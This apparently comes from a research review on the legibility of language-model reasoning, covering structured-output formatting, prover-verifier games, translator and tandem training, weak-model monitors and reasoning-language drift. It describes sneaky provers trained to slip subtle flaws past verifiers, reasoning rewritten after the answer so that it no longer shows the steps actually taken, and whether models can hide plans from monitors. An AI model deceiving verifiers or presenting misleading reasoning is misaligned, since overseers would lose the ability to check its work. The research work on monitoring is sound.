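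| CRANE | 1 | 1 to 24 more tokens than free reasoning on GSM-Symbolic | The reasoning, with its formulas in a fixed grammar |
| Switching at a trigger | 1 | 5 to 20 tokens for a small schema | The free reasoning and the answer object |
| Draft-conditioned decoding | 2 | A draft and a second step, which a smaller model can do | The draft and the formatted copy |

The compute a second pass needs depends on how much it has to rewrite. When Nguyen and colleagues had Qwen3 32B extract only the answer, the second pass wrote 2 to 5 tokens but had to read the whole first reply. If the schema also includes the reasoning, the second pass has to write much of the solution again. Even so, two passes and Fan's prompt work with almost any model, while CRANE and trigger-based switching need access to token probabilities, which many providers don't offer.

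The draft helps a reader only if the developer keeps it. Many programs keep only the JSON, which leaves the reader no better off than if the thinking were hidden.

Nguyen and colleagues give an example of the difference. Five dancers swap partners five times, and the question is who ends up with Bob. Llama 3 8B's free text ends with Helga, which is correct, and the JSON gives her option, A. But the reasoning is wrong. After the second swap, Bob should be dancing with Sam, but the text pairs him with Lola, who is with Claire. By the end, the text has both Bob and Claire dancing with Helga. The answer is correct only because Bob's next swap happened to cancel the error about his partner. A reader can find the mistake in the free text but not in `{"final_answer": "A"}`.

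The formatted answer may not match the one in the free text. In one GSM8K reply, the free text ended with $52,500 and the JSON contained "52", perhaps because the mask didn't allow a comma. In another, the free text ended with 0 and the JSON contained "30". All four numbers were wrong, so the mismatches didn't affect the accuracy score. Software could catch them by comparing the two answers, if it has both texts.

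Steps in a formatted copy are harder to check. The answer is already in the model's context when it fills in the reasoning field, as in the 2024 tests where the answer field came first, so it can write steps that lead to that answer but aren't the ones it took. If Llama had to list the dance swaps in JSON, it might correct the second one without comment and produce a sound derivation of Helga that it never used. It could also leave out a guess or an abandoned approach. The same applies to a visible reasoning field after hidden thinking, where the reader has no draft to compare it with.

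A developer can ask the second pass to preserve every step, or train a separate translator to do this. But a matching final answer doesn't show that either one kept the original reasoning. Lee and colleagues, Fan, and Nguyen and colleagues all scored final answers, so their recovery figures don't measure how often the steps in the formatted copy match those in the draft.

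## Solutions trained to be checked by a weaker model

Putting an answer into a set format helps software read it but doesn't make its steps easier to check. Llama's account of the dance swaps was in ordinary English, and a reader could still miss the wrong partner. Developers can try to make steps easier to check by rewarding a model during training for solutions that a weaker model can check. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues found that this kept solutions readable but reduced accuracy, a loss called the legibility tax. Researchers later tried to avoid this loss by having a second model write up the solution or a weaker model write part of it.

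### Training for correct answers alone

Kirchner and colleagues took a model from the GPT-4 family that had already learned from human-written mathematics and trained it on school problems by reinforcement learning. In the baseline experiment, they rewarded only correct final answers. Accuracy rose, but the solutions got longer as the model began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

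To measure the effect on readers, the researchers asked 75 contractors to judge solutions, allowing 45 seconds for each. Every contractor saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, so guessing would score about 50%. The contractors judged the starting model's solutions reliably but were slower and less accurate with the trained model's. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI's summary of the work, reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't solve reliably, where a check would be most useful.

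Some of these errors may be due to length alone, since the contractors had no extra time for long solutions. The experiment doesn't show how well they would have done without the time limit.

### One round of the game

The remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. The prover writes solutions and the verifier scores how likely they are to be right. Let c(x, z) be 1 if solution z to problem x has the right final answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1. For a prover h that is trying to help, completeness and soundness are

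$$c(x, h(x)) = v(x, h(x)) = 1 \quad \text{for every } x,$$

$$c(x, \pi'(x)) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x, \pi'(x)) = 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } \pi'.$$

Here π′ is any prover of the same type as h. A solution counts as correct if its final answer is correct, even if one of its steps is faulty.

Both models return to their original weights at the start of each round, and only the solutions used to train the verifier change. These come from the starting prover and the provers of earlier rounds. Training starts with the verifier, which compares solutions to the same problem and learns to score correct ones higher than incorrect ones.

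Next, they train the prover to convince the verifier, with a correct solution in the helpful role and a wrong one in the sneaky role. One model plays both roles, assigned at random, and the sneaky role's prompt also asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer. In the main runs, the round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones. They then add those wrong solutions to the verifier's training data, so the same trick is less likely to work in the next round.

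The reward that worked best was

$$R = \begin{cases} a\,V' & \text{if } V' > 0, \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

V′ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. The factor a is +1 if the answer matches the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and −1 otherwise.

In the helpful role, the prover earns 0.6 for a right answer that scores 0.6 above average and loses 0.6 for a wrong answer with the same score. It loses a full point for a right answer that scores below average, so it does better with a fairly convincing wrong solution than with a right one that the verifier finds unconvincing. This probably contributes to the legibility tax, because it discourages methods that work but are hard for the verifier to follow.

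Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the training went less well. The helpful and sneaky solutions developed styles that even a very small classifier could tell apart. The researchers suspect the verifier learned to recognize these styles and so had little need to detect errors.

OpenAI gives an example of how the sneaky solutions changed. Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3, so the father is 45. After one round, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna was 9, then wrote 5 × 9 = 36. After three rounds, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. Both multiplications are correct, so a reader can find the error only by going back to the question.

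### Accuracy and legibility after the game

Over successive rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the starting model's and were correct much more often. On the problem about Shawna, the starting model wrote her age as 3² = 9 without explaining why. After five rounds, the helpful prover stated each relationship before multiplying.

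The model trained with the game was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues present the accuracies in charts, which Kim and Lee read as about 60% for the game and 80% for correctness alone, so the tax was about 20 points. OpenAI says the game achieved half of the gain from correctness-only training, which implies that the model started at around 40%.

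That estimate depends on when the correctness-only training stopped, because the model's solutions became less legible with more training. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped earlier and accepted a less accurate but more legible model. If an early version had reached 60% with solutions that were still easy to check, the game would have had no advantage over stopping sooner. The contractors judged versions of the correctness-only model from only two points, 3,000 and 7,000 training steps, which are too few to show the whole trade-off.

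The main human study also tested only the helpful prover's solutions, including its honest mistakes. The paper's abstract reports that people became worse at judging sneaky solutions as training continued, but that result comes from an earlier pilot with ten contractors and a one-minute limit. The contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results, and the paper describes the pilot as potentially flawed. The studies therefore provide good evidence that the game made ordinary solutions easier to check, but little evidence about how well people can catch a model that is trying to mislead them.

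### The size of the verifier

The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining compute. With a verifier a tenth the size of the smallest of these verifiers, training became unstable. One solution to the problem about Shawna included a paragraph saying that "useful notations" would be introduced, and its final statement was that someone had paid 385 dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover's solutions became accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not get better at resisting deception.

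Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier can't check the solutions at all, while a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers tuned the training settings only for a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size, so other settings might have worked better for the smallest and largest verifiers.

New sneaky provers were then trained to attack the verifiers. None of them fooled a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size after the first round, within a limit of 8,000 training steps, but some could fool a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size until the fifth round. This shows that deception became harder, which is a weaker result than soundness. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes a guarantee against every possible prover from a low average error on a set of tasks.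 Classical proof systems offer such a guarantee because their verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, but trained verifiers don't offer one.

The approach also assumes that checking a solution is easier than finding one. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking difficult mathematics step by step, offers some support. Three models checked their own solutions, and human annotators provided the correct verdicts. All three models judged steps correctly more often than they had written correct steps. A model that approved every step would score the same on both measures, so these models must have flagged more incorrect steps than correct ones. But each model checked its own work, so the result doesn't show how much weaker a useful verifier can be.

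### A separate translator

In the original game, the prover's solution is both its working and its proof, so rewarding a readable proof also affects how the model can work. Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating the two by having one model reason freely and another turn that reasoning into a clear proof. They thought this might reduce or remove the tax. It would also avoid training the reasoning itself to look good, because they feared such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

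Kim and Lee built such a system in February 2026. They trained a solver, Llama 2 7B, only for correct answers and then froze its weights. A translator, which started from the same Llama model, read the problem and the solver's working and wrote a new solution. The verifier was a smaller model, Qwen2 1.5B.

The translator has two roles, like the prover in the original game. In the faithful role, it has to convince the verifier while keeping the solver's final answer, whether or not that answer is right. In the sneaky role, it has to convince the verifier of a wrong answer, and it receives the right answer so that it knows what to avoid. "Faithful" means only that its final answer matches the solver's, and even the solver's own working might not show which steps mattered.

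Kim and Lee prove a theorem about this game, extending a similar one by Kirchner and colleagues. The verifier commits to a strategy first, and the translator then responds as well as it can. The theorem says that the game is in equilibrium, with neither side able to gain by changing its strategy, exactly when three conditions hold:

- The translator always keeps the solver's answer.
- The verifier accepts every translation with a right answer.
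- The verifier rejects every solution with a wrong answer, whoever wrote it.

The proof rules out the alternatives. A perfect verifier would make no errors, so the verifier's error must be zero at equilibrium. If any wrong solution could earn a positive score, the sneaky translator would use it and the error would no longer be zero. If the faithful translator had changed the solver's answer, it could earn a higher reward by restoring the original.

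The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach this equilibrium. It also assumes a perfect verifier is available, and such a verifier could judge every answer correctly without using the reasoning. A "proof" consisting only of the final answer would then meet the conditions. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the translator's steps would help a weak verifier, which was the reason for training the translator.

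The training reward also differs from the theorem's. In the theorem, a more convincing translation always gets a higher reward, provided it keeps the solver's answer. In training, however, a translation of a wrong answer gets a lower reward the further its score rises above the average. The change is sensible if the aim is to avoid convincing arguments for wrong answers, but it means the theorem no longer exactly describes what the translator learns to do.

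### The translated solutions

Kim and Lee tested the models on 1,024 school mathematics problems:

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B before training | 9.6 |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0 |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9 |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3 |

The solver and the translator differ in accuracy by a single problem, so by this measure the translator removed the legibility tax. But the translator's instructions included the solver's final answer and required it to end with that answer. Keeping the accuracy therefore took little more than copying a number, which an untrained model can also do in two-pass formatting.

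Whether the translations were easier to check matters more, but there is little evidence on this. Kim and Lee did no human study. They report that the translations became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. They don't report how often the verifier accepted correct translations or rejected incorrect ones. Those rates matter because the solver got 43% of the problems wrong and the translator was meant to preserve those answers too, so a reader would receive many short, structured arguments for wrong answers.

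Their printed example shows how a translation can get shorter without getting easier to check. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. In condensed form, the solver and the two translators after eight rounds wrote:

```
Solver               Yesterday 42. Today 3 × 42 = 126.
                     Total 42 + 126 = 168.               Answer: 168
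Faithful translator  Yesterday 42. Today 3 × 42 = 126.   Answer: 168
Sneaky translator    Yesterday 42. Today 3 × 42 = 126.   Answer: 126
```

The faithful translator left out the final addition, so its steps are the same as the sneaky translator's and only the answers differ. To tell which answer is right, a reader has to notice that the question asks for both days and then do the addition. The sneaky version looks more complete because its answer is the result of its last step. The solver's original working was easier to check than either translation.

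The 22.3% for the ordinary game is also a weak point of comparison, so the gap of almost 35 points is a poor estimate of the legibility tax. The ordinary game's prover could not reason before starting the proof, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score. They also used different models and a different training algorithm from the original experiment, and they stopped the ordinary game after four rounds but ran their own for eight. In *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), the same Llama model scored 24% without any training, with two worked examples in the prompt. The test problems and settings were different, but a trained prover that scores no higher than this has probably learned little about solving problems.

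A better experiment would compare the solver and translator with a single model that reasons first and then writes its proof. It would also measure how often people or a weak verifier misjudge the solver's original working, an untrained model's rewrite and the trained translation. The existing result shows that a separate rewrite can keep a solver's accuracy, but not whether training the translator makes the rewrite easier to check. The existing experiment also used a model from 2023 and school problems, where the solver's working is already short. Condensing thousands of tokens of reasoning into a proof without losing a necessary step would be much harder.

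### Taking turns with a weaker model

Tandem training uses no verifier. West and colleagues trained a stronger "senior" model while a weaker "junior" model, which stayed fixed, wrote some of the words in each solution. The software chose at random which model wrote each word. If the final answer was right, the training made the whole solution more likely, and otherwise it discarded the solution. The senior therefore did best when it wrote in a way the junior could continue without going wrong. After training, the senior worked alone.

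In the main test, the senior was a version of Llama 2 7B trained on GSM8K, with an accuracy of 39%. It had learned that dataset's habit of repeating each calculation inside double angle brackets:

```
$8 + $6 = $<<8+6=14>>14
```

The junior was the ordinary chat version, which scored 24% and didn't use the brackets. Before tandem training, 99% of the senior's solutions contained the brackets. After 20 updates, none did, and the senior's accuracy was 33%. Its accuracy settled at around 30% with further training.

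Only part of that nine-point loss seems to come from working with the junior. West and colleagues trained the senior alone by the same method. It kept the brackets in 99% of its solutions, so the junior was evidently the reason they had disappeared, but its accuracy fell from 40% to 34%. The researchers suspect that discarding failed solutions left the senior learning mostly from easy problems. When they changed the training to include failed solutions and give less weight to the junior's words, accuracy stayed at about 40% and the brackets still disappeared. They chose these settings by how many problems the two models solved together, without looking at the brackets.

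The senior adapted to its partner with almost no loss of accuracy, but the experiment measured only a narrow kind of legibility. No person judged the solutions, and no weaker model had to find errors in them. The brackets aren't hard to read either, and removing them could make a solution harder to check automatically, because CRANE uses the same marks to find formulas.

A second test shows that the senior adapts to its partner and doesn't necessarily become clearer in general. When the junior wrote in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, the senior switched from English to the junior's language within 50 to 80 updates. That made its solutions easier for the junior to continue but wouldn't help a supervisor who reads only English. A junior might also continue from a mistake it hasn't noticed. The method has no equivalent of the sneaky prover, so training doesn't prepare the junior or the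 reader for deception.

*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared tandem training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The weaker junior model assigned higher probabilities to the words in the tandem-trained model's reasoning than to those in the GRPO-trained model's. The GRPO-trained model overused phrases typical of a formatted report, while the tandem-trained model used more phrases that connect one step to the next, such as "That is" and "This gives". Ordinary training can evidently make a solution look more structured while making it less predictable to a weaker model. Predictability is only a rough measure of legibility, because a model can also assign high probability to an error.

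### Rewarding reasoning that another model can finish

A simpler method hands over the solution only once. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and had a weaker model finish it. The stronger model earned a large reward if the weaker one reached the right answer and a small reward for its own right answer. The baseline was ordinary training for correct answers. Scores are in percent.

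| Model in training | Test | Correctness only | Reward for transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH-500 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 89.4 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AIME 2024 | 11.6 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 50.0 | 45.0 |

Qwen showed no legibility tax. Its gain on MATH-500 is negligible, since the paper also reports a baseline score of 76.8% in another comparison, but its gain on GSM8K is larger. Llama lost five points on individual answers, but when the researchers sampled 64 answers to each problem and took the most common one, it scored 63.4% with the transfer reward and 59.8% without it. Presumably, its wrong answers agreed with one another less often with the reward.

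The choice of partner also affected accuracy. Qwen scored 77.0% on MATH-500 when a smaller Qwen model finished its reasoning during training, but 74.0% when a Llama model of similar size did, which is 2.2 points below the correctness-only baseline. Related models may share habits that help one continue the other's work, so writing for an unfamiliar reader could lower accuracy more. As with tandem training, no people took part, and a reader that can finish a solution can't necessarily judge it.

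### How well weaker models can use existing traces

Most reasoning models have had no training of this kind. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured how useful these models' traces already are to weaker models in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They collected about 84,000 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics (MATH), GPQA and logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT).

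Two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama 3.2 1B, received longer and longer portions of each trace and tried to finish the problem. The main score, transfer utility, is a small model's average accuracy across all the portions. For example, if it solved 20% of problems after reading a quarter of each trace, 40% after half, 70% after three quarters and 90% after the whole trace, the score would be 55%. The actual test used steps of 2%. The comparison included only problems that all the large models had solved.

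The most accurate model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, ranked 11th of 12 for transfer utility. Across all the results, accuracy and transfer had a correlation of −0.39, where −1 would mean that more accurate models always had less useful traces. Roytburg and colleagues take this as a sign that current training produces traces that suit strong models but that weak ones can't follow.

The evidence for a general trade-off is weak. The correlation between the models' overall ranks for accuracy and transfer is only about −0.17, which could easily be chance with 12 models. Kimi K2 Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for transfer, and DeepSeek-R1 ranked fourth and third, so a model can evidently do well on both. The comparison also doesn't measure a legibility tax, because the models differ in much more than legibility and it can't show how accurate any of them would have been with more or less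 readable traces.

Length has a clearer influence. Longer traces tended to have higher transfer utility (a correlation of 0.68), probably because they leave out fewer steps. Gemma 3 12B averaged 686 tokens and ranked seventh for transfer, while Nvidia's OpenReasoning 32B averaged 5,716 and ranked second. Long traces also contained more repetition, and people might find short ones easier to read. Removing the portions that already contained the answer left the rankings much the same, which suggests that the rankings don't depend on the small models copying an answer that appeared early in the trace.

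Roytburg and colleagues then tested whether transfer utility predicts how well a weak monitor can catch errors. The monitor read complete traces and judged whether each was correct. Some traces contained the models' own mistakes. In others, another model had inserted a wrong answer and changed little else. The table gives the monitor's F1 scores on MATH. F1 combines the share of the monitor's alarms that were justified with the share of errors it caught, and a perfect score is 1.

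| Model | Accuracy over all tasks (%) | Transfer rank | F1, inserted errors | F1, natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81 | 11 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

On MATH, traces that were easier to finish were also easier to check. This relationship held after controlling for length, though it was weaker for natural errors. The smaller gpt-oss-20b was less accurate than gpt-oss-120b but ranked ninth for transfer, and it scored 0.63 on natural errors.

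On the LSAT questions with inserted errors, the monitor raised fewer false alarms on traces with higher transfer utility, but it didn't catch a larger share of the errors. On GPQA, the apparent benefit for inserted errors disappeared after controlling for length, and for natural errors the monitor's alarms were less reliable on traces with higher transfer utility. Roytburg and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the monitor's knowledge. A small model can redo a calculation in a mathematics trace, but if a chemistry trace misstates a fact outside the monitor's knowledge, a clear explanation won't reveal the error.

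The study left out the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models because their providers release only summaries of the reasoning. A summary might be easier for a weaker model to follow than the original trace, but it is a separate text written afterwards, like the translator's proof of the library problem.

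## Keeping a reasoning model's thinking readable

The prover-verifier game and its successors train a model to write solutions that someone else will read. A reasoning model does most of its work earlier, in its thinking, which developers usually train only indirectly, by rewarding correct final answers. That doesn't encourage the model to think in a language the user knows, or even in ordinary language. Developers can reward readable thinking or dictate its form, but models follow rules about their thinking much less reliably than rules about their answers, and either approach can reduce accuracy.

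### A reward for staying in one language

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an early attempt. The Chinese company DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards only for correct answers and for marking where its thinking began and ended. Accuracy on AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the thinking was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. In training the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to the target language:

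$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the thinking}}.$$

DeepSeek added the share of words written in the problem's language to the model's other rewards. For example, a model that writes 400 words about an English problem, 100 of them in Chinese, earns 0.75. DeepSeek reported that this reward slightly lowered performance. In the comparison, a distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored about the same in mathematics and a little lower in coding, which is weak evidence about how the reward affects the full-size R1. The reward measures only one part of readability, because English full of private abbreviations could earn as much as clear English.

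Other experiments suggest why a model might leave the user's language. In *Think Natively* (2025), a small multilingual model became more accurate when a similar reward was removed from its training, but it then answered every question in English. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found that reinforcement learning returned a model's reasoning to the language that dominated its original training data, while performance in languages with little data fell severely.

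### Forcing the language of the thinking

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, measured how much capability models lose when this preference is overridden without training. They gave six open reasoning models mathematics and science questions in 11 languages and told each model which language to think in. The models came from two families, Skywork-OR1 and DeepSeek's distilled versions of R1.

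When given an ordinary instruction to think in a particular language, the models often thought in another. The 32-billion-parameter R1 model thought in English 97% of the time when asked to think in French about French AIME problems. It usually thought in Chinese when asked to think in Japanese about Japanese problems, but it almost always thought in Russian when asked to.

Qi and colleagues then wrote the first sentence of the model's thinking, and the model continued from there. The sentence, written in the chosen language, meant "By request, I will start thinking in" that language. Each table cell gives the percentage with the instruction alone and then with the added sentence, averaged over languages. MGSM is a set of school mathematics problems.

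| Model | AIME, right language | AIME, accuracy | GPQA, accuracy | MGSM, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled 1.5B | 49.0 → 86.6 | 4.8 → 2.7 | 10.5 → 6.9 | 28.6 → 21.8 |
| R1 distilled 7B | 48.5 → 90.7 | 17.4 → 8.3 | 25.5 → 19.2 | 50.5 → 48.9 |
| R1 distilled 14B | 40.9 → 95.9 | 27.2 → 14.4 | 40.5 → 29.1 | 68.1 → 63.9 |
| R1 distilled 32B | 46.3 → 97.9 | 25.5 → 17.0 | 40.3 → 33.4 | 70.2 → 71.7 |
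| Skywork 7B | 27.6 → 84.1 | 31.2 → 17.2 | 26.6 → 23.4 | 57.3 → 51.7 |
| Skywork 32B | 32.9 → 95.8 | 44.8 → 29.6 | 53.6 → 39.8 | 75.4 → 71.9 |

The extra sentence nearly always produced the right language, but every model lost accuracy on the two harder sets. Qi and colleagues report that larger models lose less. On AIME, this is true only when the loss is measured as a share of the model's correct answers, which was about a third for the two largest models and 44% to 52% for the others. In percentage points, Skywork 32B lost the most on AIME, at 15.2.

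Most of the loss probably comes from the models being worse at reasoning in languages other than English, rather than from the unusual opening disrupting their reasoning. When the same kind of sentence was used to make a model think in English, accuracy stayed higher than with other languages, even if the question wasn't in English.

Qi and colleagues trained the 7B R1 model on 100 translated solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. It then thought in Thai or Telugu nearly every time and in Japanese about 80% of the time, but solved fewer problems than before. With 250 examples, accuracy recovered only slightly, and the model sometimes used the target language less often. These datasets are too small to show what a developer could achieve by training a model in Thai on as much data as models now get in English.

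A user could also let the model think in English and translate the trace. This would keep the accuracy, but the user would then check the translation, which might hide a gap or an error in the original. Qi and colleagues did not test how well people find errors in either version.

### Drift away from ordinary language

A model's thinking can stay in English and still become hard to follow. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives a mild example from a tool that translates the style of Anthropic's Claude models into plain English. The tool turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge." More extreme cases, such as fragments of GPT-5's thinking that appeared in an outside evaluation, make no apparent sense. The paper also cites Jose (2025), who found that removing the illegible parts of traces made models considerably less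 accurate, which suggests that some of this text is useful to the model.

Their October 2026 paper studies when such drift occurs. It defines the language drift of a model π as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right],$$

where P is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for problem x. The divergence D is zero if the model writes the same things with the same probabilities. It grows as the model assigns less probability to things people would write.

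Sullivan and Koller prove that a reward for correct answers puts no upper limit on drift. A model that replaces its reasoning with a private code and still answers correctly gets the same reward. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate a fixed set of examples, does limit drift, because a model that drifts too far no longer imitates the examples well. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach. From this they conclude that developers may be unable to make the thinking of the most advanced models easier to monitor without harming performance.

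The third theorem supports that conclusion less than it seems to, because the definition of drift includes the final answer as well as the reasoning. Suppose people who write a certain kind of solution get the final answer right 80% of the time and slip at the end the other 20%. A model that writes exactly the same reasoning but gets the answer right 99% of the time has drifted by 0.8 ln(0.8/0.99) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.01), or about 0.43. At 99.9% the drift is 0.88, and it grows without limit as the slips disappear, even though the reasoning stays just as clear to a reader.

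Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that all of the drift could be in the answers. They reply that if the same reasoning now leads to a different answer, its meaning has changed. This reply is fair when a wrong derivation is followed by a right answer, but not when a model simply makes fewer slips. They also say that the theorem doesn't establish how much a given limit on drift would reduce reward, and they haven't yet measured it.

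Their experiment tested the other part of the theory, that reinforcement learning allows more drift than imitation. They trained three small models on GSM8K, some by imitating human-written solutions and others by reinforcement learning, with five runs of each. They cut the traces at ten points and had three other small models predict the final answer from each portion without seeing the question. In a second test, the predictions came from other runs of the same model with the same kind of training.

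The last two columns give the readers' success on traces from reinforcement learning minus their success on traces from imitation, summarized over all portions and for versions with similar accuracy. A negative number means traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow.

| Model | Best accuracy, imitation (%) | Best accuracy, reinforcement (%) | Other models as readers | Other runs as readers |
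|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 23 | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 24 | 12 | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 63 | 79 | 0.01 | 0.39 |

Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after its answer. Llama and Gemma had to learn more new behavior. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift is a side effect of discovering new behavior. The results fit this explanation, but the study included only three models, and Qwen differs from the others in more than its starting ability. The study also used models that imitated tidy human solutions as its baseline, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning made the traces harder to follow than before training.

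The second test matters for using one model to monitor another. For Llama and Gemma, models trained in separate reinforcement learning runs on the same data were worse at following each other's traces than models trained by imitation were. A monitor may therefore be unable to follow a model's trace even if the two share an origin and training problems.

Despite drift, most of the thinking in at least some released models is still readable to a capable reader. In October 2025, Emmons and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the thinking of five reasoning models on hard problems that the models had solved. Average legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum, and coverage of the necessary steps ranged from 95.3% to 99.4%. Gemini scored some traces lower for being repetitive or convoluted, including some of Qwen3 235B's, and flagged occasional switches to Chinese in DeepSeek-R1's.

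These scores depend on the reader. gpt-oss-120b got 99.7% for legibility here, but it came near the bottom of Roytburg and colleagues' ranking, which used very small models as readers. These scores also leave out every problem a model failed, where its thinking might be more confused.

### Instructions about the form of thinking

A developer could ask a model to think in JSON or in fewer than 80 words instead of training it to. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested how often this works. It paired each of 300 mathematics, science and common-sense questions with one of six instructions: use a certain language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, write JSON, write only in capitals, or avoid commas. Six open reasoning models received each instruction twice, once for their thinking and once for their answer.

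On average, the models followed the instruction in 57.3% of answers but only 15.6% of thinking traces. Qwen3 235B had the highest rate for answers, at 78.7%, but followed the instruction in only 25.0% of its thinking traces. No model produced JSON or all capitals in its thinking, though gpt-oss-120b wrote valid JSON answers 75% of the time.

Even the 15.6% includes some accidental successes. Kwon and colleagues set each word limit so that a fifth of the model's ordinary traces would meet it, so a model that ignored the limit would still score about 20% on that instruction. Models followed language instructions most often, and DeepSeek-R1 followed them every time. But Qi and colleagues found that the full-size R1 also tended to think in English when they asked for French, so compliance evidently depends on the wording or the choice of questions.

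Models also followed instructions more often on question sets where they were more accurate. For Qwen3 235B, the correlation across the five sets was 0.86. Harder questions need longer thinking, and a longer trace offers more chances to break a rule, so the correlation doesn't show that following instructions improved accuracy. Asking a model to try again in another turn did not easily fix noncompliance. Further training on synthetic examples raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance from 11% to 27%.

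This failure to follow instructions may partly explain why thinking protects a model from the format tax, but it also means that a developer can't rely on a prompt to get thinking that software can parse.

Some safety researchers find the same weakness reassuring, because a model that can't control its thinking may also be unable to hide a plan from a monitor. CoT-Control, a 2026 benchmark by Yueh-Han and colleagues, estimates this control by giving models instructions about their thinking. Models again had less control over their thinking than over their answers, and larger models had more control over their thinking than smaller ones.

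### The first word

Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, found that much of the difficulty lies in getting started. Without any instruction, Qwen3 32B begins its thinking with "Okay" with a probability of 99.89%. An instruction to write in capitals or Spanish, for instance, lowers that only to about 99.4%. The instruction makes suitable openings more likely, but their total probability stays below 0.25% on the tasks where the first token can be checked. Once the model has written "Okay", it tends to continue in its usual style.

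They tested two ways around this. In the first, they supplied the first token or the first 64 tokens of a trace that followed the instruction, much as Qi and colleagues had supplied an opening sentence. In the second, they banned the model's usual first words, "Okay" and "Alright", and added an example to the prompt. The table gives Qwen3 32B's compliance in percent, excluding any text the researchers supplied. Leetspeak replaces letters with digits, as in "7h3" for "the". The last column comes from a separate run.

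| Instruction for the thinking | Instruction only | One token supplied | 64 tokens supplied | Usual opening banned, with example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start each sentence with a marker | 2 | 26 | 92 | 30 |
| Number each sentence | 0 | 79 | 95 | 0 |
| End each sentence with a marker | 5 | 6 | 86 | 38 |
| Write in capitals | 3 | 19 | 98 | 78 |
| Write in leetspeak | 2 | 87 | 97 | 65 |
| Write in Spanish | 4 | 88 | 93 | 60 |
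| Avoid a certain word | 25 | 23 | 32 | 47 |
| Avoid the first person | 9 | 11 | 71 | 74 |

Supplying a single token was enough to get this model to number its sentences or think in Spanish most of the time. Banning the usual openings and adding an example raised average compliance across all eight instructions from 8% to 49% for Qwen3 32B and from 3% to 37% for OLMo 3.1 32B. However, supplying one token lowered compliance on sentence numbering from 77% to 5% for GLM-5.2, a newer model. GLM-5.2 had followed about half of the instructions without help, so its low score may reflect an awkward opening.

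Performance improved much less on avoiding a particular word than on most of the other tasks. The model can continue the pattern set by an opening in Spanish, but an opening without the forbidden word looks like any other. Van Deventer and colleagues suspect that leaving things out is a separate ability. Among 12 models, those better at adding markers or changing style also tended to be better at other tasks of that kind, but not at omitting words.

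Some newer models are easier to control than the 2025 results suggest. DeepSeek V3.2 capitalized 82% of its letters when told to think in capitals, and Qwen3.6 27B wrote 96% of its thinking in Spanish when asked. This scoring is more generous than in *ReasonIF*, which gave no credit for partial compliance with the capitals instruction, so the results aren't directly comparable.

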